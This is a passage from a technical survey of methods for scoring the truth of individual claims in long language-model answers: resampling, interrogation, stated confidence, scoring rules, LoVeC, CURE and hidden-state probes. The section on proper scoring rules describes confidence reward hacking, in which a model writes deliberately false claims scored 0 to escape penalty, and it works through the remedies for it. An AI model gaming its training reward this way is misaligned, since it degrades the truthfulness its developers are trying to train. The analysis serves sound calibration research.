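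AUROCs vary more between models than between the better methods. Jiang and colleagues reported higher figures for biographies than these, but they tested other models and also scored claims that appeared only in the resampled answers. Results are closer when studies test the same model: for GPT-4o's biographies, Fan and colleagues measured 0.732 for counting supportive answers, and Bouchard and colleagues measured 0.724 for entailment. None of these studies tested a model released in 2026, so the figures may not hold for current models.

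Bouchard and colleagues also varied the number of new answers. Going from one to three raised the AUROC of claim-response scoring by 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. In Jiang and colleagues' results for plain counting, going from five answers to ten still added 0.02 to 0.03. This may be because more answers separate claims that yes-or-no verdicts had left tied, whereas an entailment model's probabilities already differ from claim to claim.

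Five answers still give only a rough score for any single claim. If a model would include a claim in 60% of its answers, there is a 32% chance that at most two of five new answers include it, giving it a score of 0.4 or less. A reader who cares about one claim may therefore want more than five answers, even though the extra answers would hardly improve the average ranking.

### Why questions fail on atomic claims

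Bouchard and colleagues explain the poor results for questions with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." Ryan is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer. A question about this claim goes wrong however one phrases it:

| Question | Problem |
|---|---|
| What was Katherine Ryan's profession? | "Comedian" and "writer" are also correct |
| Who worked as an actor? | thousands of people did |
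| Was Katherine Ryan an actor? | the question contains the answer |

The model might answer the first question with "comedian" once and "writer" the next time. Both answers are right, but the scorer counts the change as a sign of error. The third question tests little more than whether the model agrees with a suggestion.

The original sentence listed all five professions, so it leads to a better question, "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", whose correct answer is the whole list. This may be why Farquhar and colleagues got better results, since each of their statements contains several atomic claims.

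The problem doesn't affect every atomic claim. A person has only one birth year and one birthplace, so questions about Ellison's would work. A system could use questions for such claims and entailment for the rest, but Bouchard and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Interrogating the model about its own answer

Questions can still add something to resampling. A model that makes a mistake early in a long answer tends to write the rest to fit, and several resampled answers may make the same mistake. *IUQ*, by Fan and colleagues, looks for such cases by questioning the model away from its own text. IUQ stands for interrogative uncertainty quantification, and it works as follows:

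1. The model writes five long answers and splits them into claims.
2. For each claim, the model writes up to three questions and answers each one three times in a separate session, where it can't see the long answer.
3. The model estimates, as a percentage, how far these short answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. One minus the average contradiction is the claim's faithfulness $F$.
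4. A program combines faithfulness with the share of long answers that support the claim.

An unfaithful claim also lowers confidence in the claims that follow it, by an amount that shrinks with distance. The total unfaithfulness that counts against claim $i$ is

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j \le i} \bigl(1 - F(c_j)\bigr)\, e^{-\lambda (i-j)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the effect fades.

Fan and colleagues tested IUQ on six models, using 50 biographies and 50 general topics. The table gives AUROCs.

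| Test | Share of supporting answers | Closeness | IUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT-4o | 0.732 | 0.749 | 0.748 |
| Biographies, average of six models | 0.833 | 0.841 | 0.864 |
| General topics, GPT-4o | 0.705 | 0.722 | 0.733 |
| General topics, average of six models | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.740 |

The average gain over counting supportive answers is 0.03 on biographies and 0.02 on general topics, and the method uses about 47% more tokens than the graph method. Most of the gain seems to come from the questioning itself. Fan and colleagues switched off the effect on later claims for four models, and the average for biographies across those models fell only from 0.856 to 0.849. Counting alone averaged 0.825.

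They also ran a version that compares the short answers with the claims after the one in question instead of those before it. If IUQ works because models invent details to fit what they have already written, this version should do worse. On biographies, it did worse for all six models, averaging 0.846. That average is still 0.013 above counting, so over a third of IUQ's gain on biographies doesn't depend on checking the earlier text.

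### What agreement cannot detect

An agreement score estimates how often the model would make a claim again. That frequency can be higher or lower than the probability that the claim is true.

True claims score low when the model mentions them only sometimes. Under the entailment rule, a claim's score is the product of two shares:

$$\frac{\text{answers that address the point}}{\text{all answers}} \times \frac{\text{answers that agree with the claim}}{\text{answers that address the point}}$$

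For Ellison's birth year, four of five answers give a year and two of those four give 1931, so the score is 4/5 × 2/4 = 0.4. For the medal, two of five answers mention it and both agree, so the score is 2/5 × 2/2 = 0.4. The birth year scores low mainly because the answers that give a year disagree, which reflects the model's doubt. The medal scores low only because three answers omit it, and that depends more on what fits in a short biography than on whether Ellison won it.

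Using only the second share would correct the medal claim's score, but it would give no score to the textbook claim, which no answer addresses. The share would also be calculated from very few answers, only two for the medal.

Omissions are common. The biographies in Bouchard and colleagues' study averaged 80 to 96 words, and each set of ten answers contained 2.6 to 3.2 times as many distinct claims as the original answer. A typical claim therefore appeared in only three or four of the ten answers. Asking for longer answers, or naming the points each answer should cover, would reduce omissions.

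False claims score high when the model repeats them. In an example from Fan and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B described Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer, as an Irish architect and added a firm, a tower and two awards. All 11 claims in the answer were false. Three of the five long answers supported the claim that Byrne was an Irish architect, so it scored 0.60.

Interrogation exposed this error. When asked separately for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice, so the claim's faithfulness was only 0.17. Interrogation was less useful for one of the invented awards. The model named other awards when asked, but someone can win several, so the answers hardly contradicted the claim and its faithfulness was 0.72. The only strong evidence against the claim was the low agreement between the long answers, 0.20.

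Interrogation exposed the error about Byrne's profession because the model gave different answers once its original text was no longer in the context. Interrogation would probably not expose an error that the model had firmly learned. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation, because a mistake that a model makes every time is not arbitrary.

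## Asking the model how sure it is of each claim

A user can ask a model how confident it is in each claim instead of inferring its confidence from token probabilities or repeated answers. The three common procedures differ in when the model states its confidence and how much of the answer is in its input at that point.

### Three procedures on one claim

Suppose the claim is "Mara Ellison was born in 1931".

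Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Once the answer is complete, a new prompt presents the claim and asks whether it is true or false. A program then reads the probability of the token "True". If "True" has a probability of 0.54 and "False" has 0.36, rescaling the two so that they add up to 1 gives

$$\frac{0.54}{0.54 + 0.36} = 0.60$$

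Kadavath and colleagues found that models judged an answer more accurately when the prompt also contained several other answers the model had sampled. P(True) needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with most leading commercial models. A rough substitute is to ask the true-or-false question many times and use the share of "true" replies.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number requires only its text output. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues asked models to state the probability that an answer was correct. For several closed models, these numbers were better calibrated than the token probabilities, though the results for Llama 2 70B were mixed. The same approach works for a list of claims. With one prompt in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), the model receives numbered statements and is asked to write one to three sentences of reasoning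 about each, followed by a score from 0 to 100.

With inline confidence tags, the model writes a score after each statement as it generates the answer. The instruction to add scores comes before the answer begins, so each score can depend only on the question and the text written so far.

| Procedure | What the model's input contains | Result for the birth year |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | the claim, alone or with the whole answer | a probability of 0.60 for "True" |
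| Prompted number | the claim or a list of claims, alone or with the whole answer | "60" |
| Inline tag | the question and the answer up to that point | "6 out of 10", straight after the statement |

Including the whole answer in the prompt helps the model work out what a claim refers to, but it also surrounds the claim with text that the model wrote to be consistent with it. Asking about the claim alone avoids this, but the claim then has to name its subject.

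### Per-claim scores from a 2026 model

Most tests of 2026 models collect one confidence score per answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) also includes a small test of confidence in individual claims. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence score for each claim in the same response. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked the claims against Wikipedia without access to the scores. It marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers inspected these and overturned 15 of the verdicts. The final labels were 83 supported, 5 contradicted and 12 undecided.

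The AUROC was 0.884, but it averages over only five false claims, so one unusual false claim could shift it by as much as 0.2. The average confidence was 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones, so a reader who saw the average score for a contradicted claim would have little reason to doubt it.

Meyer and colleagues also compared a score given with the answer to one asked for afterwards, using 99 trivia questions. They had no access to token probabilities, so the later score, which they call P(True), is a number that the model writes. DeepSeek Flash answered 91% of the questions correctly, but its later scores averaged only 0.78. Their Brier score was also worse, at 0.132 compared with 0.042 for the scores given with the answers. For Sonnet 5, the later scores ranked the answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.959 against 0.937. The best time to ask seems to depend on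 the model, but each model made fewer than ten errors, so small differences mean little.

### Where stated scores go wrong

Stated scores often bunch near the top of the scale. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. In one condition, the 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5, but only 83% were correct. Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely. Bunching makes the scores overconfident and leaves many ties, which makes it hard to choose which claims to check first.

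Confidence scores may also vary too little with difficulty. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared results on two sets of mathematics problems after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. The success rate was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

These problems vary by model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 0.344 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models. These figures are for whole answers, not individual claims.

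A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept each trivia answer fixed and asked for confidence in two other ways, including asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. At that rate, rewording the prompt would change the warnings on one or two claims in an answer with 25. Anyone who sets a threshold should therefore keep the prompt fixed.

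Models also tend to endorse what they have just written. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) examines this bias using P(True), percentages and a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". One precaution is to present the claim in a fresh conversation, without saying where it came from. Replying "that's wrong" is an unreliable test, because the model's reaction may reflect the pressure more than the claim. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was extremely susceptible to explicit contradiction, even though it generally gave higher confidence to its correct answers.

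### Hedging words

A model can also express doubt in words, as in "Ellison was probably born in 1931". People understand such hedges easily, but a scorer can use them only if each hedging word corresponds to a fairly stable level of confidence.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models' hedges reliably reflect their internal confidence, using 13 models and 11 datasets. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they sampled new answers and measured the share that did not contradict it. For each hedge, they averaged this confidence over all the sentences that contained it. They required only that the model use a hedge consistently, even if a human reader would understand it differently.

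The averages carried over poorly to new subjects. For GPT-5, a hedge's average from one dataset differed from the internal confidence of new sentences by 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors varied less, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all had similar averages, so they were of little use for distinguishing levels of doubt.

Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from counting "no hedge" as an option. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Whether a sentence contains a hedge therefore seems more informative than which hedge it contains. Liu and Cohan's measure of internal confidence also shares the main weakness of non-contradiction scoring, which is that it misses invented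 details that other answers omit.

Hedges can be more consistent when they are based on numerical scores. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained small models to give each sentence a score that matched its agreement across resampled answers. A second model then rewrote the text with hedges that fit the scores. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between expressed and internal confidence, the rewritten answers averaged 0.82 to 0.83, compared with 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.61 for GPT-5. But a hedge that accurately reflects the model's confidence can still mislead, as it would have by presenting Llama 3.3's false claim about Rory Byrne's profession as "more likely than not".

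### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

Developers can train a model to state better confidence scores by rewarding it based on both the score and whether the claim is true. The average reward should be highest when the score equals the real chance that the claim is true. Statisticians call a reward with this property a proper scoring rule.

Suppose claims like the birth year are true 60% of the time. The table shows the average penalty for stating different scores under three rules. Squared error is the Brier score, and log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the score gives to the actual outcome.

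| Stated score | Squared error | Log loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.40 |

Squared error and log loss are lowest at the honest score, 0.60. Absolute error is lowest at 1.00, so training with it would encourage exaggeration. For squared error, the result holds for any true probability $p$ and stated score $c$:

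$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$, and the squared term is zero only when $c = p$.

However, a model can exploit a reward based only on confidence by writing an obviously false claim and scoring it 0. This receives no penalty, while an honest score of 0.60 receives an average penalty of 0.24. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can occur in training on practical datasets. One remedy is to add a point for each correct answer to the Brier reward. The average reward for an honest score of $p$ is then $p^2$, or 0.36 for the birth year, while a deliberately false claim scored 0 receives 0.

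*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same reward from the needs of users. Each user has a threshold and ignores anything scored below it. Averaging the rewards over all thresholds, each equally likely, gives the Brier reward plus the point for correctness.

### LoVeC: a score after every sentence

In *LoVEC* (long-form verbalized confidence), released in 2025 and published at the ACL conference in 2026, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to end each sentence with an inline confidence tag, a whole number from 0 to 10. Because each number covers a whole sentence, the second sentence of the Ellison reply would get one number for its three claims.

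Training starts with ordinary fine-tuning on examples, which teaches the format. It then continues with one of two methods:

- In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several tagged answers to each question. A frozen copy of the model checks every sentence against evidence and rates it from 0 to 10. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.
- In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns from pairs of answers with identical sentences. The preferred answer carries ratings from GPT-4o, and the other carries random wrong scores.

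For GRPO, the main part of the reward is based on log loss. With the score $c$ and the factuality rating $f$ both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each sentence contributes

$$1 + \frac{f \log c + (1-f)\log(1-c)}{R_{\max}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is a scaling constant. The published code also adds a small bonus for correctness, but this does not close the loophole. Under that code, a sentence with a 70% chance of being true and an honest score of 0.7 earns about 28.6 points on average, while a deliberately false sentence scored 0 earns 31.6. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of such behaviour, however. Average factuality was 0.72 before training and 0.73 to 0.74 afterwards, and the answers stayed about the same length.

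The models were tested in two settings. In free-form tagging, the model writes the answer and its confidence scores together. In iterative tagging, the text is fixed and the model scores one sentence at a time, with the earlier sentences and their scores in its input. Iterative tagging allows a fairer comparison because every method scores the same sentences. Removing the earlier scores from the input made the results worse.

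The training questions came from WildHallucinations, a set of 7,919 people, places and other subjects that users had discussed with chatbots. The tests used 183 biographies, the long-form version of PopQA, and a held-out tenth of WildHallucinations. The table gives iterative-tagging results for Llama 3 8B. The correlation compares how sentences rank by score with how they rank by factuality. The ECE is a version for graded labels. LUQ is the resampling method from Zhang's earlier work.

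| Method | WildHallucinations: ECE | WildHallucinations: correlation | Biographies: ECE | Biographies: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, direct prompt | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| P(True) | 0.236 | 0.16 | 0.286 | 0.17 |
| Prompted number | 0.221 | 0.13 | 0.253 | 0.11 |
| LUQ | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

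Without training, this small 2024 model's stated scores carried almost no information about which sentences were true. The direct prompt's low ECE on WildHallucinations is consistent with this, because ECE doesn't measure how well the scores rank true sentences above false ones. Training raised the ranking to the level of LUQ and greatly improved the calibration. As scoring rules predict, calibration depended on the reward. The ECE on WildHallucinations was 0.025 with the logarithmic reward and 0.108 with a linear one.

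LoVeC's clearest advantage over resampling is speed. In free-form tagging with Gemma 2 9B, LoVeC processed 792 test questions about 20 times as fast as LUQ on the same graphics processor. It needs no extra answers and adds only a few tokens per sentence. The comparison excludes training time, and LoVeC works only with models whose parameters the user can change.

The model is still confident in some false claims. One of the paper's sample answers is about *Daubert*, the US Supreme Court decision on scientific evidence. The model gave a confidence score of 5 to the false claim that every state had to adopt the new standard, but it gave an 8 to the false claim that a panel of scientific advisers now evaluates expert evidence. It gave a 10 to the answer's last sentence, which correctly says that the judge evaluates this evidence.

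### CURE: reasoning about each claim

CURE, the method in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trains a model to rate its confidence in each atomic claim before it writes the final answer. The model first reasons about what it might say and how sure it is of each point. It then lists the claims, each with a confidence from 0 to 1, and writes the answer using only those that pass a threshold.

One example in the training prompt is about the strike before Chicago's Haymarket riot of 1886. The claim that police killed two demonstrators gets a confidence of 0.4, while the claim that they killed several gets 0.95. The model can then keep the vaguer claim and leave out the doubtful number.

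Training has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from about 3,000 examples, in which a larger model has corrected the confidence scores using the results of a fact-check. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the preceding reasoning.
2. DPO improves the scores. Each pair contains the same claims, but the preferred version has corrected scores and corrected reasoning about them.
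3. GRPO improves the claims themselves. Each claim earns $z - 0.6$, where $z$ is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so including a claim pays only if its chance of being true is above 60%. This reward does not apply to the tokens that express confidence, which protects what the model learned in the second stage.

The separate stages matter because rewarding accuracy and calibration together failed. About 95% of the scores rose above 0.9, and the AUROC on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to produce hallucinations, was at most 0.62. As the model made fewer errors, high scores were correct more often, so the reward did little to encourage low ones. GRPO also compares whole answers that contain different claims, so the rewards mostly reflected which answer had more true claims. The DPO pairs avoid this problem because the two responses in each pair differ only in the scores and the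 reasoning about them.

The table shows claim-level AUROCs before and after the full training. The scores before training come from token probabilities, so the gain does not measure the improvement in stated confidence alone.

| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B: before | Llama 3.1 8B: after | Qwen3-4B: before | Qwen3-4B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 0.541 | 0.667 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
| LongFact | 0.591 | 0.669 | 0.542 | 0.625 |
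| Biographies | 0.691 | 0.676 | 0.513 | 0.672 |

CURE improved the ranking in five of the six comparisons, though every AUROC stayed below 0.68. The exception was Llama's biographies. Training raised the share of true claims there from 45.7% to 65.9%, but the scores became slightly worse at separating true claims from false ones, as measured by AUROC, and the ECE rose from 0.124 to 0.189.

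## Training probes on hidden states

Probes are small classifiers that predict from a model's hidden states whether part of a text is false. They don't require generating extra answers or asking the model questions, but they need labelled examples for training.

### From a hidden state to a score

A language model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to the vector through attention, and adds knowledge stored in the model's parameters through a feed-forward network. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it contains about 4,000 numbers.

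The model computes the next token's probabilities from the last hidden state, so that state carries at least as much information as the probabilities do. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) extends this ordering to the meanings of sampled answers, which carry less information still. But a probe has to learn from examples which of the thousands of numbers in the hidden state relate to truth.

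A linear probe is the simplest kind. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability that token $i$ belongs to a false statement:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose hidden states had only three numbers, and training had produced the weights (1.5, −1, 0.5) and $b = -1$. If the state at "1931" is (0.4, 0.1, 0.2), the sum is −0.4 and the probability of falsehood is 0.40. If the state at "Halifax" is (0.2, 0.7, 0), the sum is −1.4 and the probability is 0.20. Subtracting these from 1 gives the confidence scores in the first Ellison table, 0.60 and 0.80.

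Training a linear probe changes only the weights and the constant. The model itself stays the same, and so do its answers.

### The first probes

SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), one of the first detectors of this kind, used hidden states to classify short statements, many of them built from templates, as true or false. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAPLMA's accuracy was 60% to 80%.

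In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes to detect unsupported spans rather than classify whole statements. Llama 2 13B wrote news summaries, conversational replies and restaurant descriptions from given sources, and three annotators marked the smallest spans that would have to change to remove unsupported details. On an F1 measure that gives partial credit for overlapping spans, the best probe scored 0.55 on summaries, compared with 0.40 for an expert annotator. The probe matched the expert on restaurant descriptions and scored slightly lower on conversations.

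These probes did much worse outside their training data. For restaurant descriptions, a probe trained on the model's own errors detected faulty responses with an F1 of 0.90, while one trained on artificial errors reached only 0.71 on the same responses. Probes trained on one task also did poorly on others. Probes therefore need training examples that resemble the text they will score.

Semantic entropy probes (Kossen and colleagues, 2024) learn to predict, from one answer's hidden states, the semantic entropy that resampling would have given, so they need no truth labels. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.78 for these probes on short questions. SAPLMA, which is trained on truth labels, did better in nine of twelve comparisons. Like semantic entropy itself, semantic entropy probes miss errors that a model makes every time.

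### Entity probes: the training data

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to find false names, dates, citations and other entities in long answers. Entities are already spans of tokens in the answer, so a program can score each one as the model writes it, without first splitting the answer into claims.

The prompts came from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 fact-seeking questions, and LongFact++, a new set about ten times as large. Most of the new prompts cover 1,000 narrow topics, with 20 questions on each. The rest are requests for biographies, research summaries with references, and the facts of landmark court cases. The models often refused to answer questions about less famous cases, which left little to train the probe on. Each question ended with a request for as many specific details as possible.

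Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled the entities, with the error rates given earlier. It sometimes quoted text that the answer didn't contain, so a program discarded any span that did not match the answer word for word. Half of the remaining spans were no longer than five tokens. Obeso and colleagues trained the probes for their two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, on about 25,000 labelled answers from five models. Each probe reads the hidden state about 95% of the way through the model's layers.

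### A loss for spans

Labelled spans are often longer than the actual error. If the labeller marks "born in 1931" as false, only the year is wrong. The training loss therefore has two parts:

$$(1-\omega)\sum_{i} a_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{s} \text{BCE}\bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\bigr)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, also called log loss. The label $y$ is 1 for false and 0 for supported. The first sum covers every token $i$. The factor $a_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens lie outside entities and would otherwise dominate the sum. The second sum covers every labelled span $s$ and uses only the highest-scoring token in each.

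Suppose the probe gives "born", "in" and "1931" scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. Before weighting, they contribute 2.30, 2.30 and 0.36 to the first sum, so most of the penalty comes from two words that are not wrong. The second sum includes only the 0.36 from "1931". If the date were correct, the second sum would be 1.20, and the probe could reduce it only by lowering its score for the year.

During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1. The token-by-token part gives the probe plenty of feedback at the start, and the span part later concentrates the probe's scores on the most informative token. In use, an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. A system could score claims the same way, using the tokens that express each claim, but the results below are for entities.

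### Adapters and their side effects

A linear probe has to use the hidden states as they are. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are small sets of extra parameters added to the model's layers, and training them with the probe makes falsehood easier to read from the states. They also change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues limit this with a penalty, whose share $\lambda$ of the total loss they can vary:

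$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{probe}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{penalty}}$$

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with two different penalties. One is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and the other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adapted model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

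| Version | AUROC | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, no adapters | 0.854 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapters, no penalty | 0.894 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Adapters, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.894 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| Adapters, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

The KL penalty prevents the damage to the answers and lowers AUROC by only 0.004. Obeso and colleagues recommend it, but their experiments use the light next-token penalty in the third row by default. Anyone who wants the adapters' accuracy without worse answers should use the KL version, or let the original model write the answer and then run the adapted copy over the text.

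### Results on long answers

The next table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Recall is the share of false entities that a method catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. HealthBench consists of medical questions, none of which appeared in training.

| Method | LongFact: AUROC | LongFact: recall | HealthBench: AUROC | HealthBench: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
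| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The probes perform much better than the other methods, and their performance doesn't drop on medical questions. But suppose that 200 of 1,000 entities are false. At the LongFact rates, the probe with adapters would catch about 145 of them and wrongly flag 80 true ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be mistaken. With semantic entropy, about half of the warnings would be mistaken.

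Semantic entropy is at a disadvantage in this test. Obeso and colleagues cut the answer off just before each entity, sampled ten short continuations and measured how much their meanings varied. A continuation that mentions Halifax instead of a birth year counts as variation, even though it doesn't make the year less likely to be correct. They did not test agreement across complete answers, which was the best resampling method in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison.

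Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers as a partial check on whether the probes had learned the first labeller's mistakes. With the new labels, the AUROCs rose by about 0.01. This is some evidence that the probes had not learned those mistakes, although both labellers are Claude models and may make the same ones.

Asking the models directly worked much less well. In a follow-up question, the two Llama models had to say whether a sentence from their own answer contained a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models for this task barely helped. Their hidden states seem to contain information about errors that is missing from their replies.

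Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop answers early. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they replaced Llama 3.3 70B's answer with "I don't know" whenever the probe's score for a token passed 0.5. Accuracy on the questions the model still answered rose from 28% to 50%, but the share of questions it answered fell from 76% to 19%. As a result, the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 21% to 10%.

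### Transfer between answer lengths and models

Labelled trivia answers are much easier to produce than labelled long answers, but linear probes trained only on trivia had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, regardless of the number of training examples. When tested on trivia, probes trained on long answers had an AUROC less than 0.05 below that of probes trained on trivia. The trivia test was fairly easy, because it included only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five.

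Transfer between models was much better. Obeso and colleagues ran each model's probe over answers from the other four, and the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the probe's own model. A probe for Mistral Small 24B also did about as well when its training answers came from Llama 3.1 8B. Someone with an open-weight model could therefore try to score answers from a closed one, though they would have to run the text through a second model. The study covers only open models from 2024 and early 2025, so its transfer figures may not hold for closed models from 2026.

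*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the labelled dataset, *LongFact-annotations*, as training data and compares linear probes with small neural networks. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained new probes for Gemma 3 12B on LongFact++ prompts, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. One probe finds where each entity begins and ends, and the other uses the hidden states across the entity to estimate whether it is false. Obeso and colleagues' tests took the entity boundaries from the labeller, but a working system would have no labeller to supply them.

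When the second probe fires, Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects the entity in a separate context. Further probes reward good corrections during reinforcement learning. With the probes running and the best of 32 corrections chosen each time, the trained model made 58% fewer false statements than the original. Inserting the corrections into the unfinished answer accounted for 35 of the 58 points, and the model writing fewer errors unprompted accounted for 10. These figures measure the whole correction system, so they don't show how well the probes rank entities.

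### Uncertainty heads

Uncertainty heads score claims rather than entities. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, designed them to take attention weights and token probabilities as input instead of hidden states. An attention weight measures how strongly a token draws on an earlier one, and each layer has several attention heads that compute their own weights.

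The method works as follows:

1. For each token, a program collects every head's attention to the few tokens just before it, along with the logarithms of the highest token probabilities.
2. A small network compresses these numbers into a shorter vector.
3. The program adds a marker to each vector that records whether the token belongs to the claim.
4. A small transformer, the type of network that language models themselves use, processes the vectors of the whole answer together.
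5. The program averages the results over the claim's tokens, and a classifier turns the average into a probability that the claim is false.

The training answers, mainly biographies, came from 3,300 prompts. GPT-4o split them into claims and judged each claim, reasoning first and then giving a one-word verdict, for about $100 per model. It labeled the test answers the same way. Because the pipeline retrieved no evidence, the labels depend on the knowledge GPT-4o acquired in training, and a head could score well partly by predicting GPT-4o's mistakes.

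The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for finding false claims by Mistral 7B. All the trained methods had seen only biographies.

| Topic | Random | CCP | SAPLMA | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
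| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The head did best on every topic except landmarks, where SAPLMA was ahead by 0.01. A head trained on biographies that Gemma 2 9B generated in English also worked in other languages. In German it scored 0.44, compared with 0.31 for CCP.

On held-out biographies, the same architecture scored 0.64 with attention and probabilities as inputs, 0.58 with hidden states alone, and 0.59 with all three. Shelmanov and colleagues attribute the lower scores to overfitting, because hidden states contain a lot of information about the subject matter and heads that used them began to memorize the training set within one to three passes.

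The head has about 10 million parameters and adds 5% to the time needed to write an answer, compared with 8.6% for CCP in the same test. Neither figure includes the time needed to split the answer into claims.

### INTRA: scoring a claim without its answer

INTRA (Intrinsic Truthfulness Assessment), from Vazhentsev and colleagues, scores a claim by running only its text through a language model, without the original question or answer. The claim can therefore come from any source, but it must make sense by itself. The score reflects that model's knowledge rather than the writer's confidence.

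INTRA first combines the hidden states of the claim's tokens at each layer. A learned vector $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ decides how much each token counts:

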